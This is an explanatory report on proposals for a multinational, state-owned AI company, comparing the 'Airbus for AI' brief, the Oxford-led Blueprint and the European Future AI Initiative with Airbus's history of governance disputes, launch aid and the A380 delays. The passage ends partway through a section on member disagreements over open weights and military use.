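# A Public AI Company Owned by Several States: Risks, Governance Disputes and Diverging Members

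## What is a multinational public AI company, and has anyone started one?

A multinational public AI company builds and sells artificial intelligence models and is owned or controlled by several states, with or without private partners. As of early December 2026, nobody has founded one. Several groups of researchers have proposed the idea, usually comparing it to Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed jointly from the late 1960s because no single country's manufacturers could match the American ones. The closest existing project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, but it is a non-profit research laboratory rather than a company.

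The proposals are aimed at middle powers, countries that have substantial AI talent and money but are too small to keep up with the United States or China alone. Typical examples are Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

### Why states might share the cost of training

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available at the time. ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A program feeds the model text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers call this first and most expensive stage pre-training. In a second stage, post-training, they refine the model on smaller collections of examples and feedback so that it follows instructions or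 handles a particular language well. The finished weights are stored as a file, and whoever has a copy can run the model on their own machines. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

Training a model and running it (called inference) both require compute, the computing power that specialised chips provide. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and one GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour. The world's GPUs are very unevenly distributed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) measured the supply in October 2025 in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and put it at 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined.

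The case for joint ownership rests on the difference between training costs and running costs. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it does not depend on that number. Let F be the cost of training, c the cost of serving one user and n the number of users in a country. A country that trains its own model pays F + cn. If k countries train one model together and split the training cost evenly, each pays F/k + cn.

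The cost of developing a leading AI model is large and growing. In the projections that Abecassis and colleagues used in 2025, the leading training run cost $0.5 billion that year and would cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The cost of the leading chip cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years. Seven partners splitting the 2027 training run equally would pay $400 million each. Even if they wasted half of their spending, each would pay two-sevenths of the cost of a solo effort.

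By this arithmetic, sharing is much cheaper than building alone, but the calculation leaves out two things. First, a government can buy access to an American model or download an open-weight one, and then it pays none of F. Second, the company has to train its frontier model on time, because the same run a year later yields a model that competitors have already overtaken. A joint company can probably survive a good deal of waste, but it would have more trouble surviving delay.

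### The "Airbus for AI" brief

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, August 2025) sets out a plan for a "Public AI Company". Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson work at Metagov, a research organisation. Their co-authors are Robin Berjon, an independent researcher, and Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge.

Tan and colleagues begin by arguing that what middle powers have tried so far has failed. Some governments support a national champion, a favoured domestic firm such as Mistral in France. By the brief's figures, in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's Le Chat had less than 4% even in France. Foreign companies can also buy these champions, as the American chipmaker AMD did with the Finnish lab Silo after Silo had used publicly funded supercomputers. Other governments pay national laboratories to build models. Tan and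 colleagues grant that these models serve the public and protect sovereignty, but say that hardly anyone uses them because the laboratories lack risk capital and people who know how to develop a product. They see a coordination problem, in which the middle powers have enough talent and money between them but their labs and firms compete for the same funds, markets and prestige.

Under the plan each country names at least one national entity to take part. It can be a private champion (Mistral, or Cohere in Canada), a public laboratory (the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, or Japan's RIKEN), a regional coalition or something new. A joint enterprise then does four things for all of them:

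- it builds the models, above all the pre-training;
- it pools compute and expertise;
- it sells under a common brand;
- it decides on a single product, or in the brief's phrase "one API, not twenty" (an API is the interface through which other software calls a model).

Each national entity adapts the shared model to its own language, culture and data, runs it in local data centres, and deals with its own citizens and politicians. The national entities are comparable to airlines. Airbus markets aircraft, its subsidiaries in several countries make them, and airlines such as Iberia or Japan Airlines own and fly them. Similarly, a Spanish or Japanese AI company would own and operate its own post-trained version of the common model.

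The comparison fits selling models better than making them. One country can build wings while another builds the fuselage, but a pre-training run is a single computation and is harder to split between countries. Tan and colleagues would therefore divide the work by stage, with some members concentrating on pre-training and others on evaluation, fine-tuning or deployment, and would change the division as members' abilities change.

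They want to begin very small. They would start from existing open models, which they consider good enough, rather than first build a leading frontier model at an estimated cost of $2 billion. They estimate that ten people could deliver a first version in three months with 100,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $150,000. That much computing time equals about 46 chips running day and night. They recommend starting with four labs, "not twenty", and say elsewhere that two would be enough. They also leave the legal structure open. It could be a merger like Airbus, a cooperative like the early Visa, a federation of largely independent members or, most likely, a custom arrangement.

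In the brief, Tan and colleagues identify three pitfalls. The first is poor governance. A purely governmental body may be rigid and slow, while a complicated public-private one may burden its labs with administration. Governments will also want to help their own companies, and corporate lobbyists will encourage them to. Tan and colleagues cite Northvolt, the Swedish battery maker that went bankrupt, and Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project crippled by infighting. They recommend a mission centred on the product, with no permanent national quotas for contributions, "while recognising the political realities". The second pitfall is market distortion. Bad subsidies or exclusive public contracts can crowd out private firms and make the favoured ones dependent, so the company should have milestones and a plan for an orderly shutdown if it fails to deliver. The third is fading political support,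 illustrated by ITER, the international fusion reactor project, and Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system.

Two of these remedies conflict. The brief says such ventures need steady funding over many years, but a company that must be ready to close if it misses its milestones gives its members an easy opportunity to stop paying. The list of pitfalls also omits theft of the weights and serious harm from the model, which are realistic risks for a firm at the frontier.

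### The Oxford-led Blueprint

The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues followed in November 2025. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and at a French AI safety centre. The *Blueprint* calls the middle powers "bridge powers" and claims that a research and development partnership among them can feasibly produce frontier models and is essential to their sovereignty, prosperity and security.

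They argue that a state without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy its data, hold back the best capabilities, worsen the terms or cut off access. If it limits its use of those systems, it falls behind in productivity, science and arms. They compare four ways out: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions, and forming a multinational partnership. In their comparison, only the partnership does well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost together. This is a little generous to the partnership, because they judge the other three options on their record and the partnership on what its members could do if they cooperated well.

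Abecassis and colleagues argue that existing and planned public computing centres could support frontier training within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes Europeans and Canadians who now work in California, whom a partnership would still have to recruit. They do not expect the partnership to match American spending, and suggest it bet instead on promising approaches that need less scale, and on reliability, which they regard as an unmet demand among high-value industries.

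Both papers propose that countries train models together and run them at home, but they differ on the joint body's purpose. Tan and colleagues want a business whose survival depends on its product. They count "CERN for AI" schemes, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, among the research consortia that have the wrong incentives for this. Abecassis and colleagues cite both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Tan and colleagues would also build on national champions, which Abecassis and colleagues treat as a rival strategy.

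The two papers also disagree about open models. The earlier brief proposes starting by building demand for existing ones. The *Blueprint* warns against relying on them because licences can restrict military or commercial use, and security agencies may stop the release of the strongest models. Its estimates of how far open models lag vary, from more than six months in one passage to three months for certain capabilities in another.

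The two plans differ most in cost. A $150,000 prototype can show that engineers from several countries work well together, but the sum is too small for their finance ministries to fight over, so it can't show whether they would cooperate. The *Blueprint* discusses infrastructure costing tens of billions. At that scale, the ministries would have to commit before anyone had seen the partnership work.

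### Company, treaty organisation or consortium

States that want to build something together can choose among several legal forms, and the choice does much to determine who holds power and who carries the risk. Three forms matter most here. Their details vary with the founding documents and national law, but they usually work as follows.

| | Company | Treaty organisation | Research consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
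| Who owns it? | Its shareholders, here states and perhaps private investors | Nobody holds shares; the member states govern it through a council | Nobody; the partners sign a contract, and each generally owns the results it produces |
| Whom can an injured party sue? | The company, in ordinary courts; shareholders normally risk only what they invested | The organisation, but its treaty often grants it immunity from national courts | The partner that caused the harm, since the consortium usually has no legal existence of its own |
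| Who gets the revenue? | The company, which may pay profits to shareholders | The organisation's own budget | Each partner, from whatever it makes of its results |
| Who can dismiss the management? | The board, whose members the shareholders choose | The council of member states | Each partner for its own staff; the partners together can usually replace the coordinator |

CERN is the usual example of a treaty organisation in this debate. *Building CERN for AI*, a design from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes up European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's call for a similar institution for AI. The institution would give leading researchers first-rate resources and the freedom to work on trustworthy AI, a purpose that doesn't require customers.

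OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of a dozen European universities and firms, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha, formed to build fully open language models in 35 languages, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. One of its two leaders, Peter Sarlin, co-founded Silo, the Finnish lab that AMD bought. Tan and colleagues think projects like this suffer from having to split a limited budget among about twenty research agendas.

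States can combine these forms by signing a treaty and then setting up a company under it, as Britain, Germany and the Netherlands did for Urenco, which enriches uranium. A foundation, an association or a company can be non-profit, so the term does not identify a legal form. It means only that nobody may take the surplus out as profit, and does not specify who appoints the people in charge.

### The European Future AI Initiative

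EFAI is called a multinational public AI company. The French president's office announced it on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI*, and the title of the English version describes it as a "landmark public-private venture". The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The other twenty members of the European Union are not founders. The Élysée presents EFAI as the seven governments' initiative "with" the European Commission, so the Commission is a partner in the project. EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

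The funding figures come from press reports and are not equally reliable. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says operations will start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The figure for the public contribution of computing time, 100 million GPU-hours a year, is the least certain. It appears in Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that software wrote and no person read before publication. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously.

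At about $1.50 per GPU-hour, the price in the "Airbus for AI" brief, 100 million hours would be worth $150 million a year, nearly as much as the private money. It is unclear whether the billion already includes this computing time. If it does, EFAI has little public cash. If not, the laboratory's total resources are considerably larger than the headline figure.

The accounts of its purpose differ too. Telecompaper describes a joint laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Le Fil IA reports that it would study new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world, and work in the open. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes the seven states' scheme as a collaboration to foster start-ups. The first two descriptions are compatible but the third differs, perhaps because the same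 Paris summit produced so many other announcements. Eight companies, including Airbus, Mistral, Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, pledged joint AI projects there, and 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion. Hürriyet Daily News reports those pledges separately from the seven-state scheme, and they do not belong in EFAI's budget.

Little is public so far about the people who will run EFAI. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) notes. The committee only advises, so the important question is who may appoint and remove the director: the seven governments, the Commission, the private funders who bring most of the announced money, or a board that includes all of them. CFG wrote of a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative that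 France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The near-identical name suggests that EFAI is the same project with more members and a later launch date.

EFAI is closer to the *Blueprint* than to the other proposal. It pools public compute, and if Le Fil IA is right about the new architectures, it is making the sort of bet that Abecassis and colleagues recommend to countries that cannot win on scale. Tan and colleagues would presumably object that a non-profit laboratory has no reason to build what customers want. That objection would be decisive for a company, but it matters for EFAI only if its founders want market share.

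### What could go wrong

Some of the dangers apply to any joint venture of states and others come from the nature of AI models:

- The member governments may want different things from the company, and may disagree about military use, openness or safety.
- Decisions that need the consent of several governments may come too late.
- Members may pay unequally or in arrears, and may demand contracts and jobs for their own firms in return.
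- A dominant owner, a supplier or a lobby may bend the company to its own ends.
- A member may leave, or may stay on paper while it gives its best people and chips to a laboratory of its own.
- If the model does serious harm, or someone steals its weights, each owner may be able to say that another was responsible.
- The company may never obtain enough chips, money and staff to compete, however well its owners get on.

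## How did Airbus cope with several governments as owners?

Airbus began as an agreement between governments, spent thirty years as a partnership of national manufacturers, and became a single company only in 2001. The governments gave up most of their remaining control in 2013. Anyone who proposes an "Airbus for AI" has to specify which of these arrangements they mean, because the owners usually changed the arrangement only after it had begun to damage the business.

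### Britain leaves, and its wing-maker stays

In September 1967 the French, West German and British governments agreed to develop the A300, a wide-body airliner for short routes, and to pay the whole development cost. Britain had a 37.5% share, and Rolls-Royce was to supply the engine. Airlines showed little interest in the 300-seat design, and late in 1968 the manufacturers withdrew it and proposed a smaller one. Hansard, the official report of British parliamentary debates, records in *European Airbus* that the British government told Parliament the prospects of an economic return had been too poor. Britain left the project in April 1969.

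Accounts of Britain's reasons for leaving differ. Kingsley-Jones, in *After 30 years, Airbus is ready for its new life*, cites doubts about an early return on a planned £60 million. Alex, in *How Airbus took off*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, says that Britain left because the smaller aircraft could use a cheaper American engine in place of the Rolls-Royce one. In the Commons debate that Hansard (1969) reports, an MP pressed the minister, Tony Benn, to protect a planned British rival, the BAC 3-11, and suggested inviting the manufacturer Hawker Siddeley to join it. *Perfidious Albion?*, a scholarly article on the withdrawal, rejects the idea that Britain acted irrationally or out of hostility to Europe. These explanations are compatible, because a government that is about to lose the engine contract and has another aircraft on offer at home will probably judge a weak sales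 forecast more harshly than its partners do.

The A300 survived partly because Hawker Siddeley stayed after the British government left. In June 1969 the company signed its own agreement to design and build the wings as a private venture, with about 20% of the production work. France and Germany split the ownership equally. Ten years later Britain returned as an owner through British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, but with a 20% share instead of its original 37.5%. The manufacturer could remain without its government because one firm can build wings separately and sell them to the others.

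### Owners who were also suppliers

In December 1970 the partners founded Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), a French legal form in which independent firms share a business. This let them avoid a cross-border merger at a time when Europe had no single market and each country had its own company and tax law. The partners were jointly liable for the GIE's debts.

| From | Owners of Airbus |
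|---|---|
| 1970 | French partner 50%, German partner 50% |
| 1971 | French 47.9%, German 47.9%, Spanish 4.2% |
| 1979 | French 37.9%, German 37.9%, British 20%, Spanish 4.2% |
| 2001 | EADS (a merger of the French, German and Spanish partners) 80%, BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) 20% |
| 2006 | EADS 100% |

Around 1997, according to FlightGlobal, the GIE employed about 2,200 people in management, sales, marketing and customer support, while the partners had close to 30,000 working on Airbus aircraft in their own plants. Each partner made money from Airbus in two ways. It sold parts to the GIE at a fixed price in dollars, and as an owner it received a share of whatever the GIE had left after selling the aircraft and paying its suppliers.

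A little algebra shows why this set the partners against one another. Suppose that the GIE sells its aircraft for R and pays the partners P in total for their parts, and ignore outside suppliers. A partner that owns a share s of the GIE, does a share w of the work and spends C on making its parts ends up with

wP − C + s(R − P), which is the same as (w − s)P + sR − C.

A partner gains from higher parts prices if its share of the work is larger than its share of the ownership, and loses if it is smaller. According to FlightGlobal's figures for the A320, the narrow-body airliner of the 1980s, British Aerospace had 24% of the work and 20% of the ownership. If all the partners had raised their prices by the same percentage, adding $100 million in total, British Aerospace would have gained $4 million. Aérospatiale, the French partner, had about 34% of the work and 37.9% of the ownership, and would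 have lost $3.9 million.

Partners had an even stronger reason to argue for a higher price on their own parts. A partner that obtained one more dollar for its parts received the whole dollar as a supplier and lost only its ownership share of that dollar in reduced profit. British Aerospace would have kept 80 cents of the dollar, and CASA, the small Spanish partner, nearly 96.

Mike Turner, who ran the British side of Airbus for seven years, described this conflict to Jasper in *Mike Turner of 20% stockholder BAE Systems explains why the AIC move is vital*. Turner said that in every project a partner first asked whether it was above or below its ownership share, and the answer determined "which game you played". After launching the A320, the partners took many years to agree on what each would be paid for its parts, and by then half a percentage point was worth a great deal of money.

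The arrangement also made costs hard to see. Because prices were fixed, each partner had a good reason to make its parts cheaply and keep the saving. It had as much reason to hide the saving, since the others would demand a lower price next time. The GIE published no profits, and with four currencies and several accounting standards, even the partners could not work them out exactly. Airbus's financial controller, Ian Massey, could not see the partners' costs, so when Airbus feared a price war with Boeing in the mid-1990s, he could do little more than tell the owners, "I don't care what your costs are, but cut them by 25%."

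A seven-member supervisory board, which included the presidents of the four partner companies, might have corrected all this. It decided workshares and the launch of new aircraft, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Turner admitted that he and the other members put their duty to their own companies above their duty to Airbus. British Aerospace once fought to stop wing work going to Germany. Under one strange compromise, the wings of the A320 left Britain fully equipped, while those of the larger A330 and A340 went to Bremen for fitting out. Turner remarked that only one of these solutions could be the best.

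Yet the GIE worked well for a long time, mainly because its founders kept design, purchasing and sales under one management. They had learned from the supersonic Concorde, for which Britain and France had divided the sales territory, with results that Massey called a disaster. Airbus started with one sales team and one final assembly line. While the owners argued over how to divide the money, the team under Roger Béteille, the French engineer in charge of the A300, decided what to build. Béteille spent his time finding out what airlines wanted. He cut the number of seats, made English the working language and forbade metric measurements so that the aircraft would be easier to sell in the United States.

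### Launch aid

Governments paid for much of the development through launch aid. A government lent its national manufacturer part of the cost of a new aircraft, and the manufacturer repaid the loan mainly through a levy on each aircraft sold. If the aircraft sold badly, the government lost money too. American Compass (2023), a conservative American think tank that favours industrial policy, puts total launch aid up to 2018 at more than $22 billion and says the terms were better than those commercial lenders offered.

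The British loan for British Aerospace's part of the A320 required the company to repay £50 million on a fixed schedule between 1990 and 1992 and £200 million through a levy on sales, according to Hansard (1986). The terms included a return for the government above inflation. By February 1997 the Treasury had received £250.2 million on the £249.3 million it had lent (Hansard, 1997). By 1998/99 receipts had reached £334.6 million, according to a table in Aviation Strategy. The same table shows £447.1 million lent for the A330 and A340 and only £7.3 million returned. Those two aircraft had been in service for about five years, so the low figure mostly reflects how long repayment takes, even for an aircraft that sells well.

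Launch aid lets a government share the risk of a joint venture's product without owning shares or sitting on the board. But each government lent to its own manufacturer for that manufacturer's part of the aircraft, which tied the money to the national division of work. Each partner also had to arrange its own finance, so a new aircraft depended on every partner's budget and priorities. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited launch aid to a third of a programme's cost, though the two sides later fought a long trade dispute over it.

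The same tool would be difficult to use for an AI model. Abecassis and colleagues project a training run costing $2.8 billion in 2027. If governments lent a third of that, about $930 million, in return for 10% of the model's revenue, the model would have to bring in $9.3 billion in revenue before they recovered even the principal. The A320 entered service in 1988 and airlines still fly it in large numbers, but AI models age much faster. For this reason, Tan and colleagues suggest recovering investments over two or three years in an appendix on running AI as a public utility, and a single model may not stay competitive even that long. A government could instead take a levy on all of the company's revenue, but then it would carry much the same risk as a shareholder and would probably want a shareholder's say.

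### How four partners became one company

By the mid-1990s the partners broadly agreed that Airbus had outgrown the GIE. They planned to turn it into an ordinary company by the start of 1999 but failed, partly because they could not agree on the value of the factories each would contribute or on which of them should have vetoes. Aviation Strategy's *What does EADS mean for Airbus and the A3XX* describes years of squabbling over the factories' value. In 1998 Aérospatiale also feared that a merger between its British and German partners would leave it outnumbered. Turner recalled that Aérospatiale's president then announced he "was not prepared to play any more".

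Two things ended the deadlock. Airbus wanted to build the A380, a double-deck airliner that would compete with Boeing's 747 and cost more than $10 billion to develop. Turner doubted that the partners could divide an investment of that size without first pooling their factories, because they would have had to agree on the value of a wing relative to a cockpit. Meanwhile, Aérospatiale Matra, the German partner Dasa and CASA were merging into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), which reduced the negotiating parties from four to two. EADS and BAE signed the deal in June 2000, and the European Commission (2000) authorised it that October. The new company owned the factories, so the argument over what each owner should charge for its parts largely disappeared.

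Airbus expected the change to save €350 million a year from 2004 (about $308 million at the time), a little under 2% of its 1999 sales of $16.7 billion. Turner explained that there was little duplication to remove because each partner already specialised. If the estimate was about right, the everyday waste in the old structure was tolerable. But the partners couldn't commit themselves to a very large new project under that structure.

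### Paired chiefs and the A380's wiring

The new company still had politically sensitive owners. When EADS was founded, the French state and the French group Lagardère together held about 30%, the German carmaker DaimlerChrysler held another 30%, and the Spanish state had a smaller stake. To balance French and German influence, EADS had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German holder of each post. In 2005 the economist Paul Seabright wrote in *National and European Champions* that the latest Franco-German dispute over the chief executive's nationality did not inspire confidence in how the company was run.

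The crisis came the following year. Airbus built the A380's front and rear fuselage sections in Hamburg, installed much of their wiring there, and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. Each aircraft needed roughly 530 kilometres of cable. The German and Spanish sites were still using version 4 of the design software CATIA, while the French and British sites had moved to version 5. The two versions did not exchange data properly, so engineers' changes to the structure did not carry over reliably into the wiring drawings. Many of the cable bundles that reached Toulouse were too short, and workers had to pull them out and rewire the early aircraft largely by hand.

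The first A380 reached its customer, Singapore Airlines, in October 2007. AviationPros' opinion piece *Airbus Learning the Hard Way about the Strings Attached to Government Money* put the programme two years behind schedule and $2 billion over budget. EADS's own estimate was much higher. In October 2006, it expected the delays to reduce its operating profits by €4.8 billion by 2010. Airbus had an operating loss of €572 million in 2006 and €881 million in 2007, according to a US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, which attributes much of this to the weak dollar. The cable's title describes Airbus as still "forging a corporation from a consortium" seven years after the legal merger.

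National ownership made the A380's problem more likely and probably harder to fix, but it does not fully explain it. AviationPros quotes a columnist who blamed French and German partners for caring more about the division of work than about sales. That is plausible for the software, since the national sites had developed as separate companies with their own tools, and nobody had made them change. But private companies can fail in the same way. Boeing, which had no government owners, spread the design and manufacture of its 787 across suppliers in several countries and delivered the first plane more than three years late.

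It did complicate the response. The twin leadership stayed in place after the crisis began, as an economist noted in a comment published by the business school IESE (2011). Airbus had three chief executives between July and October 2006. BAE sold its entire 20% stake in Airbus to EADS that autumn.

### The states give up their vetoes

In July 2007 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, met in Toulouse and announced that EADS would have one chief executive and one chairman. Louis Gallois, a Frenchman, became chief executive. A German became chairman, and another German, Tom Enders, took over Airbus. This gave the company a clear line of command, but the two governments had agreed it between themselves and still balanced the top jobs by nationality.

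Five years later Enders, by then running EADS, tried to merge it with BAE to create a much larger defence and aerospace group. The merger needed the consent of Britain, France and Germany, which argued over the size of the state shareholdings and the location of headquarters and jobs. The companies abandoned the plan in October 2012, and by most accounts, including their own, Germany's opposition was decisive. The German government held hardly any EADS shares directly at the time, because Daimler, DaimlerChrysler's successor, represented the German side. But the government's consent still mattered because EADS depended on it for defence orders and political support.

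The failure led to the most important reform. In December 2012 the main shareholders agreed to end the pact that had given the French and German sides joint control, and the change took effect in April 2013. France and Germany would each hold around 12% and Spain about 4%. The three states lost their power to block ordinary business decisions, and most directors had to be independent, but France and Germany kept special rights over sensitive defence activities. Daimler and Lagardère sold their remaining shares, and EADS later took the name Airbus. Transparency International's *Airbus Group*, an assessment from about 2020, puts the states' combined holding at 26%, so the states gave up much more control than ownership.

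### Who gained from the public money

There are no reliable accounts from which to calculate whether Airbus was worth its cost to the public. Seabright and Damien Neven therefore built a simulation of the airliner market, which they published in 1995 as *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case*. Such a simulation estimates what manufacturers earn and what airlines pay, both with Airbus in the market and if it had never entered. Ten years later, Seabright summarised the results: Airbus was likely to earn a comfortable return on the public money behind it, but most of the gain came at the expense of Boeing's profits, and consumers benefited only modestly.

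Consumers gained little because a third manufacturer pushed prices down through competition but also raised production costs. Aircraft get cheaper to build as a manufacturer makes more of them, and Airbus took sales from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so every manufacturer's cost per aircraft was higher. Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing bought in 1997, so the market soon had two large manufacturers again. Seabright concluded that such subsidies might make sense for Europe but were self-defeating for the world as a whole.

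If this is where the profits came from, they may not be available in AI. Europe could take a share of Boeing's profits because Boeing was making large ones. Tan and colleagues, in their comparison of the two industries, list "limited pricing power" among the features of AI. A joint company in such a market would have less profit to capture, and its members would have to justify the cost on grounds of sovereignty or security instead.

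Political sponsorship also has drawbacks that appear in no loan agreement and are harder to measure. Seabright's chapter *The Hidden Costs of Political Sponsorship of Industrial Firms* (2011) examines them, and Tan and colleagues cite it when they mention the failure of the A380. At Airbus, these drawbacks probably include the paired chiefs and the time spent balancing nationalities. IESE adds that sponsored firms often postpone cost-cutting because they expect a rescue, and that they face no threat of takeover by a more efficient foreign rival.

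In his 2005 paper, Seabright argues that politicians are much slower than private investors to close failing projects, though he knows of no rigorous evidence that they are worse at picking winners. Closing failures is a large part of how an economy improves. In a study he cites, half of the growth in labour productivity in British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992 came from better plants replacing worse ones. The A380 partly illustrates the problem. By Alex's account, Airbus never came close to recovering the aircraft's $25 billion development cost, and it announced the end of production in 2019, six years after the states had lost their vetoes. A single case is weak evidence, however, and the loss of orders from the A380's largest customer would have forced the decision eventually.

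### Was it state ownership that made Airbus succeed?

One of the two common readings of this history credits the states. American Compass dates Airbus's first operating profit to 1990, twenty years after its founding. Alex places profitability in the mid-1990s, and the difference is hard to settle because the GIE published no accounts. Few private investors would have waited so long. State-owned airlines also placed early orders when nobody else would. In 1977 Airbus won its first American customer, Eastern Airlines, by lending it four aircraft on trial for one dollar, an offer no ordinary private company could have afforded.

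The other reading is that Airbus succeeded because governments kept out of the way. Massey pointed out that the founders signed the 1969 agreement in the weeks between two French presidencies, and said politicians had been able to support Airbus "but not to interfere". Alex gives most of the credit to Airbus's attention to customers and to managers who were willing to annoy their governments, for example by choosing the American engine. State support alone was clearly not enough, since Concorde had plenty of it and failed commercially. Unidata, a computer consortium of French, German and Dutch firms founded in 1973, had no clear leader and collapsed within two years as its members promoted their own machines. Quaero, a 2005 Franco-German search engine project, split along national lines and ended in 2013.

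The dates count against a simple version of the second reading. By 2000, before the merger into one company and long before the 2013 reform, Airbus had sold more than 4,000 aircraft and Turner was content with its 50% of the market. It did most of its catching up under the awkward old structure, with public money. But during those years the governments behaved more like patient lenders than managers, at least on aircraft design. The evidence therefore favours a combination of explanations, in which state money got Airbus into the market and worked because the governments left product decisions to Béteille and his successors. The later reforms made that restraint less dependent on the goodwill of whoever was in office. This is still an inference from one success, and Airbus was lucky in its rivals, since Lockheed left the market after heavy losses and Boeing later damaged itself badly.

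### How far the comparison with AI holds

Seabright doubted in 2005 that many other industries could copy Airbus. Aircraft have very high fixed costs, become much cheaper to make in large numbers, and differ from one another less than most advanced products do. An airline wants to carry a certain number of people a certain distance, safely and on little fuel. Success therefore depends on focus and long commitment, and a government willing to spend without limit can provide both. He thought most kinds of software were quite different, because their makers have to be flexible and respond to the unexpected.

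Frontier AI has features of both. Its training costs make it resemble aerospace. Tan and colleagues cite an assessment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which finds that the market for large AI models has the conditions of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But developers also change methods and products quickly. Governments may be able to provide the commitment, but Airbus's history offers little evidence that they can provide the flexibility.

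Airbus also had different customers from an AI company. Airlines were few and many belonged to states, so governments could arrange the first orders, such as Air France's order for six aircraft in 1971. AI models have hundreds of millions of users and many business customers. Tan and colleagues accept that this makes demand hard to organise, and conclude that governments will have to help mainly by supplying compute, talent and models. In the same brief, they recommend that public services commit in advance to using the company's model. That would help at the start, but governments could not make consumers or private firms do the same.

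Open-weight models have no equivalent in aviation, since nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707. Building on these models would give the joint company a quick start, but its customers can download them too, and may see no reason to pay for its version unless it is clearly better.

Countries cannot divide a pre-training run as they divided the A300, and this difference is the hardest to assess. Airbus gave each government a factory to show its voters, whereas all the members' contributions to an AI company would end up in one set of weights. Chips at least have a market price, but members might argue for years over how much a collection of Polish texts or a team of Dutch engineers had added. The advantage is that one team running one computation is already close to the integrated company that Airbus took thirty years to become, and it avoids the problem of separate sites producing incompatible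 drawings, as Hamburg and Toulouse did. The difficulty is persuading a government to pay for a data centre and a research team that are both in another country.

The greatest problem is the pace of AI development. Tan and colleagues contrast aircraft programmes that last for decades with AI models that developers release every quarter. The Airbus partners could spend years after the A320's launch arguing about payments, because the aircraft would be on sale for decades. An AI company that argued for that long would be dividing the revenue from a model that customers had stopped using. It would need something like Airbus's 2013 arrangements from the day it was founded, with independent directors and no national vetoes over ordinary business. Airbus's governments accepted those terms when the company could already raise money without their help, but the founders of an AI company would have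 to ask for them while they still depended on the governments for nearly everything.

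## What would the member states disagree about?

The governments behind Airbus could argue for years about money and factories partly because they agreed on what an airliner was for. The owners of an AI company would not have that agreement, because the same model can be a commercial product, a research instrument, a public service and part of a weapon. Governments could found the company together with different uses in mind, and they might not notice until a decision forced them to choose.

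### Business or research, open or closed

Once the company has a working model, its members will disagree about how to use the next block of computing time. Governments that joined for market share will want to make the model cheaper to run and fix what customers complain about, while those that joined for science will want to try an unproven method that may lead nowhere.

Non-profit status only postpones this argument. EFAI's planners intended from early on to create companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, lists spin-outs among the project's aims, and CFG approves of a plan to hand such firms over once "private capital can take over". But a spin-out has to register, hire and pay tax somewhere. Seven governments that agree entirely about research could still disagree over where the first successful spin-out is based, or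 whether the laboratory's private funders may buy into it before anyone else.

Members would face the question of whether to publish the model's weights as soon as a training run ends. Publication can't be undone once thousands of people have downloaded the file, whereas closed weights can still be published later. Members who want to wait therefore always have a reasonable argument, but those who want openness lose something with each month of delay because the model ages. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration but leave the choice to the founders, who could license the model, run it centrally for the members, publish it, or combine these options.

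The commercial disagreement over publishing the model's weights may be smaller than it looks. CFG argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from the systems and services around the weights, such as deployment systems, safety tools and help with legal compliance. If so, the company could publish its weights and sell those. Members that want revenue would still have reason to worry, because any hosting firm with cheaper electricity could sell access to the same model. Members may also disagree about which models are too dangerous for anyone to publish.

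### Armies, languages and training data

Military use becomes an issue when one member's defence ministry asks for a licence. Abecassis and colleagues count stronger armed forces among the benefits of a partnership, and CFG wants the European laboratory to take on "security-sensitive and dual-use work" (dual-use means both civilian and military), but Le Fil IA describes EFAI as an open laboratory. One institution can do both open and security-sensitive work only if it separates them, with separate networks and security-cleared staff, which makes it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish. Some will object to military work on principle. Many German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to research for peaceful purposes.

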